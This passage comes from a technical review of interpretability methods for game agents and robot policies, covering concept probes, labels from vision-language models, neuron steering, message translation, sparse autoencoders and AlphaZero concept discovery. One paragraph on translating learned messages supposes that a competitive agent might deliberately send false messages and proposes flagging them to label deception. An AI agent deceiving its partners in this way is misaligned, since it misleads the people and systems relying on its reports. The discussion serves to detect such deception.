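Researchers can add a probe to a finished agent, but g is part of the agent and needs labels during training. An earlier method labelled every frame, which took between 1 and 15 million labels per game. Ye and colleagues needed only 300 to 5,000 because they chose the frames carefully.

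They work in two to five rounds. In each round, the current agent plays and the program keeps a small random share of the frames (10% in most games), since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. This continues until the program has several times more frames than it can afford to label. It then trains five separate copies of the concept network on the labels collected so far and requests labels for the frames on which the copies disagree most. For a concept with a fixed set of values, the disagreement is

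α(s) = 1 − (largest share of copies that predict the same value)

If three copies predict that a door is open and two that it is closed, α is 0.4. If all five agree, α is 0 and a label would probably add little. The program retrains g with the new labels, freezes it, and then trains f by reinforcement learning. The improved agent reaches new parts of the game, which supply frames for the next round.

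Which step mattered most depended on the game. With only one round, the agent that balances a pole on a cart earned 53% of the achievable reward instead of 100%. Without the random thinning of frames, the agent that has to find a key and open a door dropped from 99% to 78%. The agent that crosses a small grid with moving obstacles depended most on selecting frames by disagreement, and dropped from 99% to 58% without it.

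Ye and colleagues compared exact labels from the game's program with labels from GPT-4o, a vision-language model released in 2024. The table gives the reward as a share of what an agent can earn with exact concepts. The concept error is the share of wrong values, except for the cart, where it is the mean squared error.

| Game | Labels | Reward, exact labels | Reward, GPT-4o labels | Concept error, exact labels | Concept error, GPT-4o labels |
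|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Key and door | 300 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Moving obstacles | 300 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Pong | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o did best on a three-by-three grid, where it got the agent's coordinates wrong only 3 to 4% of the time. On the slightly larger grid with the door, it was wrong about whether the door was open in 38% of frames, compared with 50% for random guessing. An open door disappears from the image in this game, so GPT-4o had to notice that something was missing. It also did badly on speeds, which it had to estimate by comparing several frames. Its error of 0.01 for the pole's angle is small mainly because the angle only ranges from about −0.21 to 0.21. Always answering zero would give an error of about 0.015 if all angles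 were equally common.

The Pong results show that the share of wrong labels can be misleading. With 1,000 exact labels, the agent's concept error was 0.65, but it still earned 99% of the reward. With 5,000 GPT-4o labels, the error was slightly higher at 0.71, but the agent earned just 13%. Each quantity in Pong has between 88 and 704 possible values, and only the exact value counts as right. The agent with exact labels probably missed by a little, and the agent with GPT-4o labels by a lot. High reward is therefore poor evidence that an agent's named concepts are accurate.

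Better annotators should reduce these errors, and current vision-language models may already do much better than GPT-4o. But choosing frames by disagreement can't correct a mistake the annotator makes every time, because all five copies will learn it and agree. A probe trained on such labels would learn the mistake too, and would still score well on test frames labelled by the same annotator.

Later work uses vision-language models in other ways. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, used one to identify the objects relevant to a robot's task from a written description. The robot's policy learns to reconstruct these annotations as a side task, rather than taking them as input, and receives extra reward based on the accuracy of the reconstruction, which directs its exploration towards the right objects. Training tolerated both artificial errors and the model's own mistakes, and a real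 robot arm trained this way succeeded in 80% of attempts at one task. Noisy labels can therefore be good enough to guide training, but testing a probe requires more accurate ones. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) also uses vision-language models to make agents interpretable.

For image classifiers, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways to get labels of this kind. One measures how similar an image is to the concept's name in a learned space shared by images and text. Another uses an object detector that accepts any description and marks where it finds a match. The third asks a vision-language model whether the concept is present, much as Ye and colleagues did. In a game, the detector would be the natural choice for labelling a ball's position, but a concept like "can the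 agent move left?" has to be put to the vision-language model as a question.

### The instruction as a label

A vision-language-action model receives its task in words, so the instruction seems to label its goal without extra annotation. If the instruction is "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", every moment of the run gets the label "milk". *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such labels describe what robots do.

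They kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changed only the object named in the instruction. The new object was always visible and within reach. In simulation, they tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two related policies, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which were also trained to predict how the scene would develop. They also tested the first two on real robots. The table shows which object the robots moved towards or tried to pick up.

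| Setting | Policy | Newly named object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The robots usually completed the task with the wrong object, so they were still able to act. On the real robot, π0.5 succeeded with the original object in 74.2% of trials and with the newly named object in 5.8%.

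Jiang and colleagues then probed π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 for the object named in the current instruction. They paired each of ten simulated scenes and six real scenes with six objects. For every pair, they averaged the activations over the instruction's tokens, and they trained linear probes on each layer. The probes identified the named object almost perfectly, both before and after developers fine-tuned the models on the robot tasks.

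But the tokens include the object's name, and Jiang and colleagues report no raw-input baseline. The near-perfect score shows that the network retains the name, but is little evidence that the network has adopted the object as a goal.

A second set of probes identified the scene from the same tokens, also almost perfectly. This result is more informative, at least on the real robot, where the same six instructions occurred in all six scenes. The probes therefore couldn't have identified the scene from the words, so the network must have mixed information from its other inputs into the instruction tokens.

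### Why a robot can register an instruction and not follow it

The training data is the most likely reason, as it was for the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. Robot datasets often pair each scene with a single task. If one arrangement of groceries always comes with the instruction to pick up the tomato sauce, a policy can learn the right movements from the arrangement alone.

A small invented model shows how a probe can then succeed while the robot ignores the instruction. Two of a policy's activations are t, which is 1 if the instruction names the tomato sauce and −1 if it names the milk, and c, which is 1 in scenes that came with the tomato sauce in training and −1 in scenes that came with the milk. The robot reaches for the tomato sauce if

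0.2t + c > 0

and for the milk otherwise. In training, t and c always match, so the sum is 1.2 or −1.2 and the robot always takes the right object. If someone now asks for the milk in a tomato-sauce scene, the sum falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and the robot still reaches for the tomato sauce. A probe on t would be right every time.

In this model the instruction affects the computation, but too weakly to change the choice. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they converted the activations of intermediate layers into predicted movements and found that naming another object changed these predictions. Their comparison used one successful run per policy. It measured only the size of the change, so it can't show whether the predicted movements shifted towards the new object.

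The robots did use language, however. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on tasks that differ in the object to pick up, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on tasks that differ in their goals. Replacing only the nouns lowered success much less, to 96.6% and 81.5%. A plausible explanation is that policies rely on words most when the scene alone doesn't determine the task.

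To see what fine-tuning changes, Jiang and colleagues broke down the variation in the activations of the instruction tokens into 12 components. For each component, they calculated how much of the variation (R²) one can explain by knowing the scene, the named object, or both:

due only to the object = R²(both) − R²(scene)

due only to the scene = R²(both) − R²(object)

Fine-tuning lowered the first quantity and raised the second for all 12 components in every layer Jiang and colleagues analysed from the second onwards. The named object remained readable, but the scene accounted for more of the variation. They also used the network's attention to estimate how much each kind of input contributes to the movements. For π0.5, the instruction's share was at most 28% in one set of simulated tasks, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% in another simulation. They say that these analyses don't establish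 a causal mechanism. A stronger test would amplify the direction for the named object and check whether the robot switches to that object, as the invented model would if t were more than five times as large.

Information can also go unused because it duplicates other information. *Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) found this for past camera images. A linear probe could partly reconstruct the previous scene (R² of 0.398) from the activations of Octo-Small, a robot policy that receives the current and previous frames. When Liao and Cao subtracted everything that could be predicted from the current frame and probed for the remainder, the best R² was only 0.019. They also replaced the activations for the previous frame with those from another run. The effect of this swap on the robot's movements grew reliably only when they blacked out the current frame completely.

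Instructions can still help label goals if researchers compare them with behaviour. In the few trials where π0.5 reached for the newly named object, its activations may differ from those in trials where it still reached for the old one. A probe trained to predict the object the robot reaches for, and tested within a single scene, would come closer to detecting the robot's goal than one trained to predict the object named in the instruction.

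### Steering by neurons with names

Vision-language-action models also contain words in a more direct sense, because developers build them from models that output text. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used this to name individual neurons without any labelled examples. One part of each layer produces its output as a sum over neurons:

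output = Σ_i f_i(x) w_i

Here f_i(x) is how active neuron i is on input x, and w_i is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the output in proportion to its activity. Each w_i has the same format as the network's final output, so one can calculate which tokens it would make most likely. If the top tokens for a neuron are words like "slow", the neuron gets that name. Häon and colleagues found such patterns in the top tokens about as often in π0 as in the vision-language model it was built from, although π0 had been trained on robot data to output only movements.

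They then set groups of neurons with similar names to a fixed high activity. In simulated tasks with another model, OpenVLA, activating "fast" neurons made the robot's hand move 27.7% further on average than activating "slow" neurons. The effect varied widely between settings and was slightly negative in at least one.

In an experiment with a real robot arm, Häon and colleagues first fine-tuned π0-FAST on recordings in which the arm carried a toy at various heights or speeds. The instructions did not mention height or speed. Activating "low" neurons gave the lowest paths, and activating "slow" neurons gave the slowest movements. For speed, they only calculated the movements that steering would have produced, while the arm carried out its normal ones. Activating randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, and adding the word to the instruction had less effect than activating the neurons.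 Activating "high" and "fast" neurons made hardly any difference, and Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movements as high and fast.

This is causal evidence that some named neurons influence the movements, which the probes for instructed objects lack. But it concerns how the robot moves, not what it is trying to achieve. The names can also be misleading, since a "slow" group may mix careful movement with getting stuck, and Häon and colleagues found that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks. The method doesn't work on an agent trained without language, because its outputs include no words to name a neuron with.

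### Translating learned messages

Agents without language can learn to coordinate by exchanging lists of numbers when developers train them together on a shared task and give them a communication channel. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) gives a method for translating these messages into human phrases. In one of the paper's games, two cars that can't see each other have to cross the same junction without colliding.

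Translators usually learn from texts that exist in both languages, but there are none for English and the agents' code because nobody speaks both. People can play the same game as the agents, however, and their transcripts show which phrases they use in which situations. Andreas and colleagues therefore treat an agent's message and a human phrase as equivalent if both would give a listener the same belief about the speaker's situation.

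Let x_a be what the speaker observes, x_b what the listener observes, and z a message or phrase. By Bayes' rule, a listener who knows how speakers use z should believe

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ_x p(z | x) p(x, x_b)

The distance between two beliefs β and β′ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

D(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(x_a) log [ β(x_a) / β′(x_a) ]

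The score q(z, z′) is the average of this distance over the situations in which speakers are likely to use both z and z′. The translation of an agent's message is the phrase with the lowest score.

As an invented example, suppose the speaker's car is in the junction half the time and the listener sees nothing relevant. The agent sends message A in 90% of cases when it is in the junction and 10% when it isn't, and otherwise sends message B. People say "crossing" in 20% of cases when they are in the junction and 2% when they aren't, but they mostly say "okay" in both situations.

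| | Chance that the speaker is in the junction | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 90% | | |
| Message B | 10% | | |
| "Crossing" | 91% | 0.0005 | 1.84 |
| "Okay" | 45% | 0.45 | 0.29 |

A therefore translates as "crossing" and B as "okay". Matching each message with the phrase people use most often in the same situations would have given "okay" for both, because people rarely say "crossing" even when they are crossing. "Okay" is a poor translation of B because B almost rules out a car in the junction and "okay" conveys little information, but people in this example have no better phrase.

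Andreas and colleagues prove that a low score limits the harm from translation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the score is at most D, a listener who chooses the best action given their beliefs loses at most √(2D) in average reward. The bound is about 0.03 for A but 0.76 for B, and a bound that large guarantees very little. Their method did better than a more conventional translation criterion in the driving game and two games about identifying pictures, both at helping agents and people cooperate and at predicting the speaker's situation.

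Andreas and colleagues could also have matched messages by the actions they cause in listeners. In one of their examples, a speaker has to tell a listener whether a hexagon is large, using a language that only distinguishes shapes with few sides from shapes with many. "Few" would make the listener pull the right lever, although it is false. They matched beliefs instead because they wanted people to understand the agents correctly.

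A translated message is close to a statement, which agents without language otherwise lack, and a program could check it against the state of the game to help label deception. In the example, the program would flag every A sent by a car outside the junction. In a cooperative game these are presumably mistakes, but a competitive agent might send them on purpose. The method would work best for rare lies, because if the agent sent A equally often in both situations, A would give the listener no information and would no longer have a meaning that could be false. The method also requires that the agents have a channel for messages and that people have played the same game, which rules out most board-game networks and robot controllers.

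### What words from outside leave open

None of these sources directly labels an agent's aim. Suppose a delivery robot, told to fetch milk, takes a long route past its charging station. The instruction gives every step the label "milk". A vision-language model given the camera images can add "near the charger", and if the robot messages other robots at that point, the translation may also be "near the charger". All these labels are correct, but they would be just as correct whether the robot wants to recharge or prefers wide corridors.

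If asked what the robot is trying to do, the vision-language model would infer its answer from the same images. If it also saw the instruction, it would probably repeat that instruction, which would have been the wrong label for most of the robots that Jiang and colleagues tested. If it saw the rest of the recording, it could name the object the robot eventually picked up, but labelling from later behaviour risks mistaking accidents and side effects for intentions.

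To label the aim, researchers would have to move the charger, as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun. Even with the changed instructions, a robot's aim can remain unclear. A robot that reaches for the tomato sauce when told to get the milk may be trying to get the tomato sauce, or it may have learned to reach for a particular spot on the table. Researchers would have to swap the two objects to find out.

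## Finding concepts in an agent without labels

Labels can only describe concepts that someone has already thought of. Unsupervised methods need only recordings of an agent's activations to start. They look for structure in those activations, and people then work out what it means.

### Parts that add up

Non-negative matrix factorisation breaks activations down into parts. It suits layers whose values never fall below zero, such as AlphaZero's main layers. The recorded activations form a matrix Z, with one row per recording and one column per number in the layer. The method looks for two smaller matrices, A and F, that minimise

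‖Z − AF‖², with no negative entries in A or F

Each row of F is a factor, a pattern over the layer's numbers, and A holds the amount of each factor in each recording. The researcher chooses the number of factors, and a program improves A and F in turn from random starting values. Suppose three recordings are (2, 0, 1), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 1). Two factors describe them exactly, because the third recording is the sum of the first two. Factors can only add, so each tends to represent something present in the input.

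AlphaZero's main layers hold 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can treat each square's numbers as one recording and draw each factor as a map of the board. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues, who also trained the supervised probes on AlphaZero, report that factorising these numbers produced several factors people could interpret. They take this as further evidence that the network encodes human concepts.

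People interpreted the factors, and people can find a meaning in many patterns of squares. If a factor looks like "squares that Black attacks", someone can check this by computing the attacked squares from the rules and comparing them with the factor's map. But the computed squares are a label, so the factorisation only postpones the need for labels.

### Clusters as an agent's only input

K-means clustering sorts activations into K groups of similar ones. It starts with K centres, assigns every activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until nothing changes. This reduces

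Σ_i ‖h_i − μ_c(i)‖²

where μ_c(i) is the centre of the group that contains activation h_i.

The four chess positions from the first example show how k-means can miss a concept. The check positions had activations (3, 2) and (5, 4), and the other two had (1, 0) and (1, 2). Two clusters that match the labels give a sum of squared distances of 6. Putting (5, 4) in a cluster of its own lowers the sum to 5.33, which is better by the k-means criterion, but separates the two check positions. K-means stops once it reaches either grouping, so the result depends on the starting centres.

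*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) tested whether clusters keep the information a Go agent needs to play. Pravetz trained three agents on a 7-by-7 board, two by reinforcement learning and one by imitating the Go program GnuGo. Each agent's network turned a board position into a list of 128 numbers, and Pravetz grouped these lists into 64 clusters. He then trained a small new policy for each agent that received only the number of the current cluster. The strongest agent won 99.1% of its games against GnuGo with this restriction and 98.5% without it.

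Pravetz tested whether the clusters affect the moves by replacing the cluster in each of 500 positions with five others. The move changed in 69.4% of cases. Pravetz calls this causal evidence that the clusters drive the agent's behaviour, but it applies only to the new policy, whose only input is the cluster. The original network may not use these clusters as units.

In another test, he replaced the policy's moves with random ones whenever the position belonged to a given cluster. Doing this for the most common cluster, which covered 33.0% of positions, lowered the win rate from 100% to 90.6%. Doing it for a cluster that covered 15.4% of positions lowered the win rate to 51.8%. Someone with time to interpret only a few clusters should therefore choose them by their effect on play instead of their frequency.

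The win rates are weak evidence on whether the clusters capture strategy. The imitating agent won 98% of its games even though all its positions during play fell into one cluster, so its restricted policy could not respond to the board. GnuGo is evidently easy to exploit on such a small board.

The clusters also depended on the starting centres. Pravetz compared three runs on the same activations using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and got 0.214. A second measure, normalised mutual information, was higher at 0.587, and he concludes that the runs found much the same structure. Even so, a name given to a cluster in one run may not fit any cluster in the next.

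The method failed on the Atari game Breakout. An agent that had earned 15.1 points per life earned 0.3 when it was given only clusters, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that k-means can treat frames as similar even when they require opposite moves because the ball is heading in different directions. K-means groups activations by overall distance, and a difference that decides the next move may add very little to that distance.

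Pravetz did not name any clusters, and suggests adding descriptions in natural language later. He matched clusters between agents and transferred a policy from one agent to another. This produced win rates of 69.5% and 76.4% for two of six pairs, while the other four stayed below 50%. If matched clusters had the same meaning, a name given to a cluster in one network could be reused for its match in another. But the matched cluster centres were barely similar, and their similarity did not predict whether a transfer would work.

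### Discrete codes for video

Vector quantisation turns activations into symbols in much the same way. It learns a codebook of K vectors e_k and replaces each activation z with the number of the nearest one:

s = argmin_k ‖z − e_k‖

*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) applied this to V-JEPA 2, a video world model trained without text to predict the representations of hidden parts of a video. Liu left the model unchanged and trained a codebook on its activations. Five of the codebook's eight symbols were in use. Liu then compared how often the symbols occurred in videos of actions chosen to differ in grasp angle, object shape or timing.

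The frequencies differed reliably but slightly in all three comparisons, with 0.036 to 0.117 bits of mutual information between symbol and action. Liu compares this with the 3 bits that eight symbols can carry, but a symbol can carry at most 1 bit about which of two equally common actions a video shows. For scale, a code that identified the action correctly 70% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions, would carry about 0.12 bits.

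Liu interprets the small differences as a sign that the model represents many actions through a shared physical core. The differences could also be small because the eight-symbol code discarded distinctions that the model makes.

The action categories of the video dataset reintroduce human labels here. These categories only stand in for physical properties, because videos of two actions can also differ in their backgrounds. Liu leaves direct control of the physical variables to later work. He also points out that a symbol has no meaning until someone finds out which conditions produce it.

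### Sparse autoencoders

A cluster or code gives each activation a single symbol, but a chess position can be a check, an endgame and a lost cause all at once. A sparse autoencoder can mark several properties together. It rewrites an activation h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, using only a few of them each time:

ĥ = b + Σ_i α_i u_i, with α_i ≥ 0

Here u_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, α_i is how active the feature is, and b is a constant vector. A small network computes the α_i from h. Training adjusts this network and the dictionary to minimise

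‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i α_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. The dictionary usually has more features than the layer has numbers, because networks seem to represent more properties than they have numbers and to spread each property over many numbers.

In the chess example, the average activation was (1, 1), check added (3, 0) and a lost queen added (0, 2). A position with both is at (4, 3), and separate features can rebuild it with a penalty of (3 + 2)λ = 5λ. A single feature in the direction (3, 2) also rebuilds it exactly, with a penalty of only √13 λ ≈ 3.6λ. If check and a lost queen always occur together in the recordings, the dictionary with the lowest penalty therefore has one feature for both, and a person who looks at that feature's strongest examples could name it after either. Adding positions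 with only one of the two makes separate features necessary, although the dictionary may keep the combined feature too.

### Sparse features in a hidden-rule game

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sorts nine objects into four buckets without knowing which of two rules applies in each episode. Each rule assigns every shape to a bucket, and no shape has the same bucket under both. The agent's only feedback is whether the game accepts or rejects each move. The trained agent often tried a move that fit one rule and switched to the other rule if the game rejected it, which is a sensible strategy.

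Tan and colleagues added a third term to the autoencoder's objective, which rewards features from which a linear readout can reproduce the agent's preferences among its possible actions:

‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σ_i z_i + 0.1 ‖Gz − ℓ‖²

In this formula, z contains the feature activations, ℓ contains the agent's scores for its possible actions, and G contains the readout weights. The method needs no human labels, but it uses the agent's own outputs as a target.

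To score the features, they labelled 10,000 decisions by the shape and the bucket the agent had chosen. A feature's precision for a concept is the share of its activations in which the concept is present. They grouped all features with a precision of at least 0.8 and counted the group as active whenever any member was. Recall is the share of the concept's cases in which the group is active.

| Concepts | Recall of the group | Precision of the group |
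|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

Perfect recall for the buckets is less impressive than it looks, because the groups were wrong about half the time and because the extra term trained the features to preserve the action, which includes the chosen bucket. A group can be much less precise than its members. Suppose ten features are each active in 100 decisions, and 80 of these are the same correct ones for all ten features while the other 20 are different errors. Each feature has a precision of 0.8, but the group is active in 280 decisions and right in only 80, a precision of about 0.29.

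One feature was most active when the agent put a circle into bucket 1 at the start of an episode. The move succeeded about half the time, as expected before the agent can know the rule. Tan and colleagues interpret the feature as part of a strategy of testing one rule first, but it could equally represent just that first move and not a rule. Changing the feature and checking whether the agent switches rules would help decide between these interpretations.

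### Sparse features in robot policies

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They trained sparse autoencoders on the vision-language-action models OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA. The OpenVLA dictionary had 16,384 features, with about 50 active at a time. The training used no information about the task or whether the robot succeeded.

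Ahmed and colleagues still needed labels to name the features. They first fixed a list of concepts, including states such as "bowl grasped" and decisions such as "gripper closing next". The simulator marked where each concept was true. On a real robot, the labels came from the arm's joints, sensors in the hand, and an object detector that takes a text description. They named a feature after a concept if the concept was true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature was active, and the feature was active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept was true. They kept the name only if the feature passed the same test on new episodes.

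They applied the same rule to the layer's raw numbers and to random directions. The table shows how many concepts received a name that held up in simulation.

| Policy and task | Sparse features | Raw numbers | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 |
| π0.5, four tasks | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |

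On OpenVLA, neither of these controls yielded any named concepts, nor did a dictionary trained on an untrained copy of the policy. The named features were also far more stable than the Go clusters, with 81 to 83% of the features shared between two dictionaries trained from different starting points.

Supervised probes still found more concepts than sparse features did. On the real robot, a linear probe could read every concept on the list, while sparse features at the end of the instruction covered 14 in one task and 6 in the other. If a concept has labels, training a probe is a more reliable way to find it. Sparse features are more useful for splitting the activations into pieces that someone can inspect one at a time.

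Ahmed and colleagues also held single features at a high value while the robot moved. On OpenVLA, this pushed the arm in the direction the feature was named for in 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, whereas steering along random directions raised it by at most 8 percentage points. On π0.5, the arm moved the opposite way. Activating a feature for movement along +x reduced the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. Directions found by supervised probes had the same problem. Similarly, when Jeong and colleagues pushed along the direction for a higher hand, the hand went down. A feature can therefore predict the movement it is named for but cause a different one when changed.

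To detect failures, they trained a logistic regression on the recent activity of the named features, using episodes labelled as successes or failures. On π0.5 in simulation, this detector recognised failed episodes with a ROC AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for one that used all the activations, and raised half as many false alarms. On the real robot, it scored 0.70 and 0.60 on the two tasks, with margins of error that included chance.

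The detector's score is a weighted sum, so we can trace it to the features that raised it. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, Ahmed and colleagues would report that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. But an inactive feature is weak evidence that the policy does not represent the concept, because their rule accepts features that miss up to 95% of a concept's cases.

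Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, wrote a short diagnosis from the record of named features. It gave the right type of failure, judged against the simulator, for 15 of 48 failures on OpenVLA and about a third of those on π0.5. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in the list of concepts, which was written in advance and so limited what the unsupervised method could explain.

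### Contrasts from an agent's own search

Factorisation, clustering and standard sparse autoencoders describe whatever varies in the activations, including much that is irrelevant to the agent's choices. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) starts from the choices instead. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, guided by a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search spends more time on promising lines and ends with one chosen line and many rejected ones, all starting from the same position.

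Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero preferred the chosen line because of some concept, and that a direction v in the network's activations represents this concept. They run the positions of both lines through the network. If z_t⁺ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line and z_t⁻ the activation after t moves of a rejected one, they look for the v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for every t up to T

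The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it sets most entries to zero, which keeps the concept as simple as possible. As printed, the formula also allows v = 0, so it needs a minimum gap between the two sides to produce a direction.

Suppose a layer has two numbers and the required gap is 1. Subtracting the rejected line's activation from the chosen line's gives (2, 1) after one move and (2, −1) after two. The solution is v = (0.5, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 both times. The second number gets zero weight because it is higher for the chosen line after one move but lower after two.

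AlphaZero can also choose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, in which case Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. The choice may also be arbitrary, because the two lines are equally good. To exclude such cases, they required a rejected line to have a clearly lower value or clearly fewer visits in the search. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer version of the paper, gives the thresholds as a value difference of 0.20 and/or a visit difference of 10%. Schut and colleagues also used rejected lines that branch off later along the chosen line, because each further comparison rules out more accidental directions.

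This gives a contrastive dataset without language. For text, an experimenter writes two versions of an instruction and knows which contains the concept. Here, AlphaZero's search produces two lines of play and marks one as preferred. The lines share their starting position, so most properties of the game cancel out. But the mark shows only which line AlphaZero preferred, not why. A direction that represents "this player is winning" would also satisfy every inequality, since the chosen line normally leads to a better position.

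They tested the optimisation on concepts that already had labels, requiring v to score higher on positions with the concept than on positions without it. On new positions, the inequalities held about 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for themes from a collection of strategy puzzles, and 76% for terms from Stockfish's evaluation. Ten examples were often enough for the pieces. The method can therefore recover a known concept from correct labels, but this test doesn't show that AlphaZero's preferences are equally good labels.

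### Filtering for useful and unfamiliar concepts

Most of the directions were not useful, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. These positions should involve something the program learned late in training.

Next they tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. For every direction v, they collected prototypes, which are more positions where v separates the chosen line from a rejected one. As the student, they used the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

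Students trained on prototypes improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations by self-play. But they also became better at random positions than the students trained on random positions, so the prototypes may have taught some general skill in addition to the concept.

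The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and calculated the main directions of variation in each set. They then measured how well each set could rebuild v:

novelty = (error using k directions from human games) − (error using k directions from AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

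There was some reason to expect concepts unfamiliar to human players. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and positions from human games spanned 7,857, although the raw boards were about equally varied. But the score only shows that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games. Human players may know an idea well but rarely get positions in which to use it.

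### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues left the concepts unnamed. They gave prototypes as puzzles to four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, to see whether the players could learn a concept from examples alone. The players solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for that set, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each player worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept in each set.

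| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with this average imply at least 0.3. With a standard error of 0.3, the gain would still be larger than chance would usually produce, but much less certain.

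The experiment also can't show that the players learned these particular concepts. They may have learned to look for the kind of surprising move that AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely with such experienced players. A control group that studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated puzzles would help separate the two explanations.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king so much that AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against weaknesses for long-term aims,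 but warn that this description may be incomplete. They also calculated its relation to labelled concepts and found links to "space" and "recapture". Those names came from Stockfish and from people, so this step also relied on labels.

Some puzzles were poor examples. In a drawn position, AlphaZero made a move that forced the draw immediately, and the grandmaster objected that other moves would have kept winning chances at no risk. AlphaZero's training does not reward one drawing move over another, so its choice there may not express a concept. The filter for arbitrary choices may miss such cases if it requires only a difference in visits.

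### What the search can contrast

The method can only find concepts that differ between a chosen and a rejected line. AlphaZero tries to win in every line it considers, so the method can't find the goal of winning, or any fact that stays true whichever line it plays. It is better suited to tactical and positional aims that some lines achieve and others don't. Even for these aims, it looks for a single linear direction that uses few of the layer's numbers, while Schut and colleagues point out that a plan may serve several aims at once.

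Other agents that search or plan could also supply such pairs. For example, a robot that uses a world model to compare action sequences chooses one and rejects the others. But for the delivery robot that passes its charging station, the resulting direction could represent either the charger or wide corridors.

An agent that doesn't search leaves no record of rejected lines. The Sokoban network did briefly hold two routes for a box before one suppressed the other, and the suppressed route could serve as the rejected line. But Taufeeque and colleagues relied partly on labels from the agent's later behaviour to recognise the two routes in the activations.

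## Whether unsupervised methods can replace labels

Sparse autoencoders, clusters and contrasts from search all needed labels in the end, if only to find out what the method had found. Anyone who hopes to do without labels altogether has to accept three premises:

1. The agent holds the state in question, such as its goal, as an internal variable separate from the others.
2. An unsupervised method can isolate this variable.
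3. People can recognise the variable once the method has isolated it.

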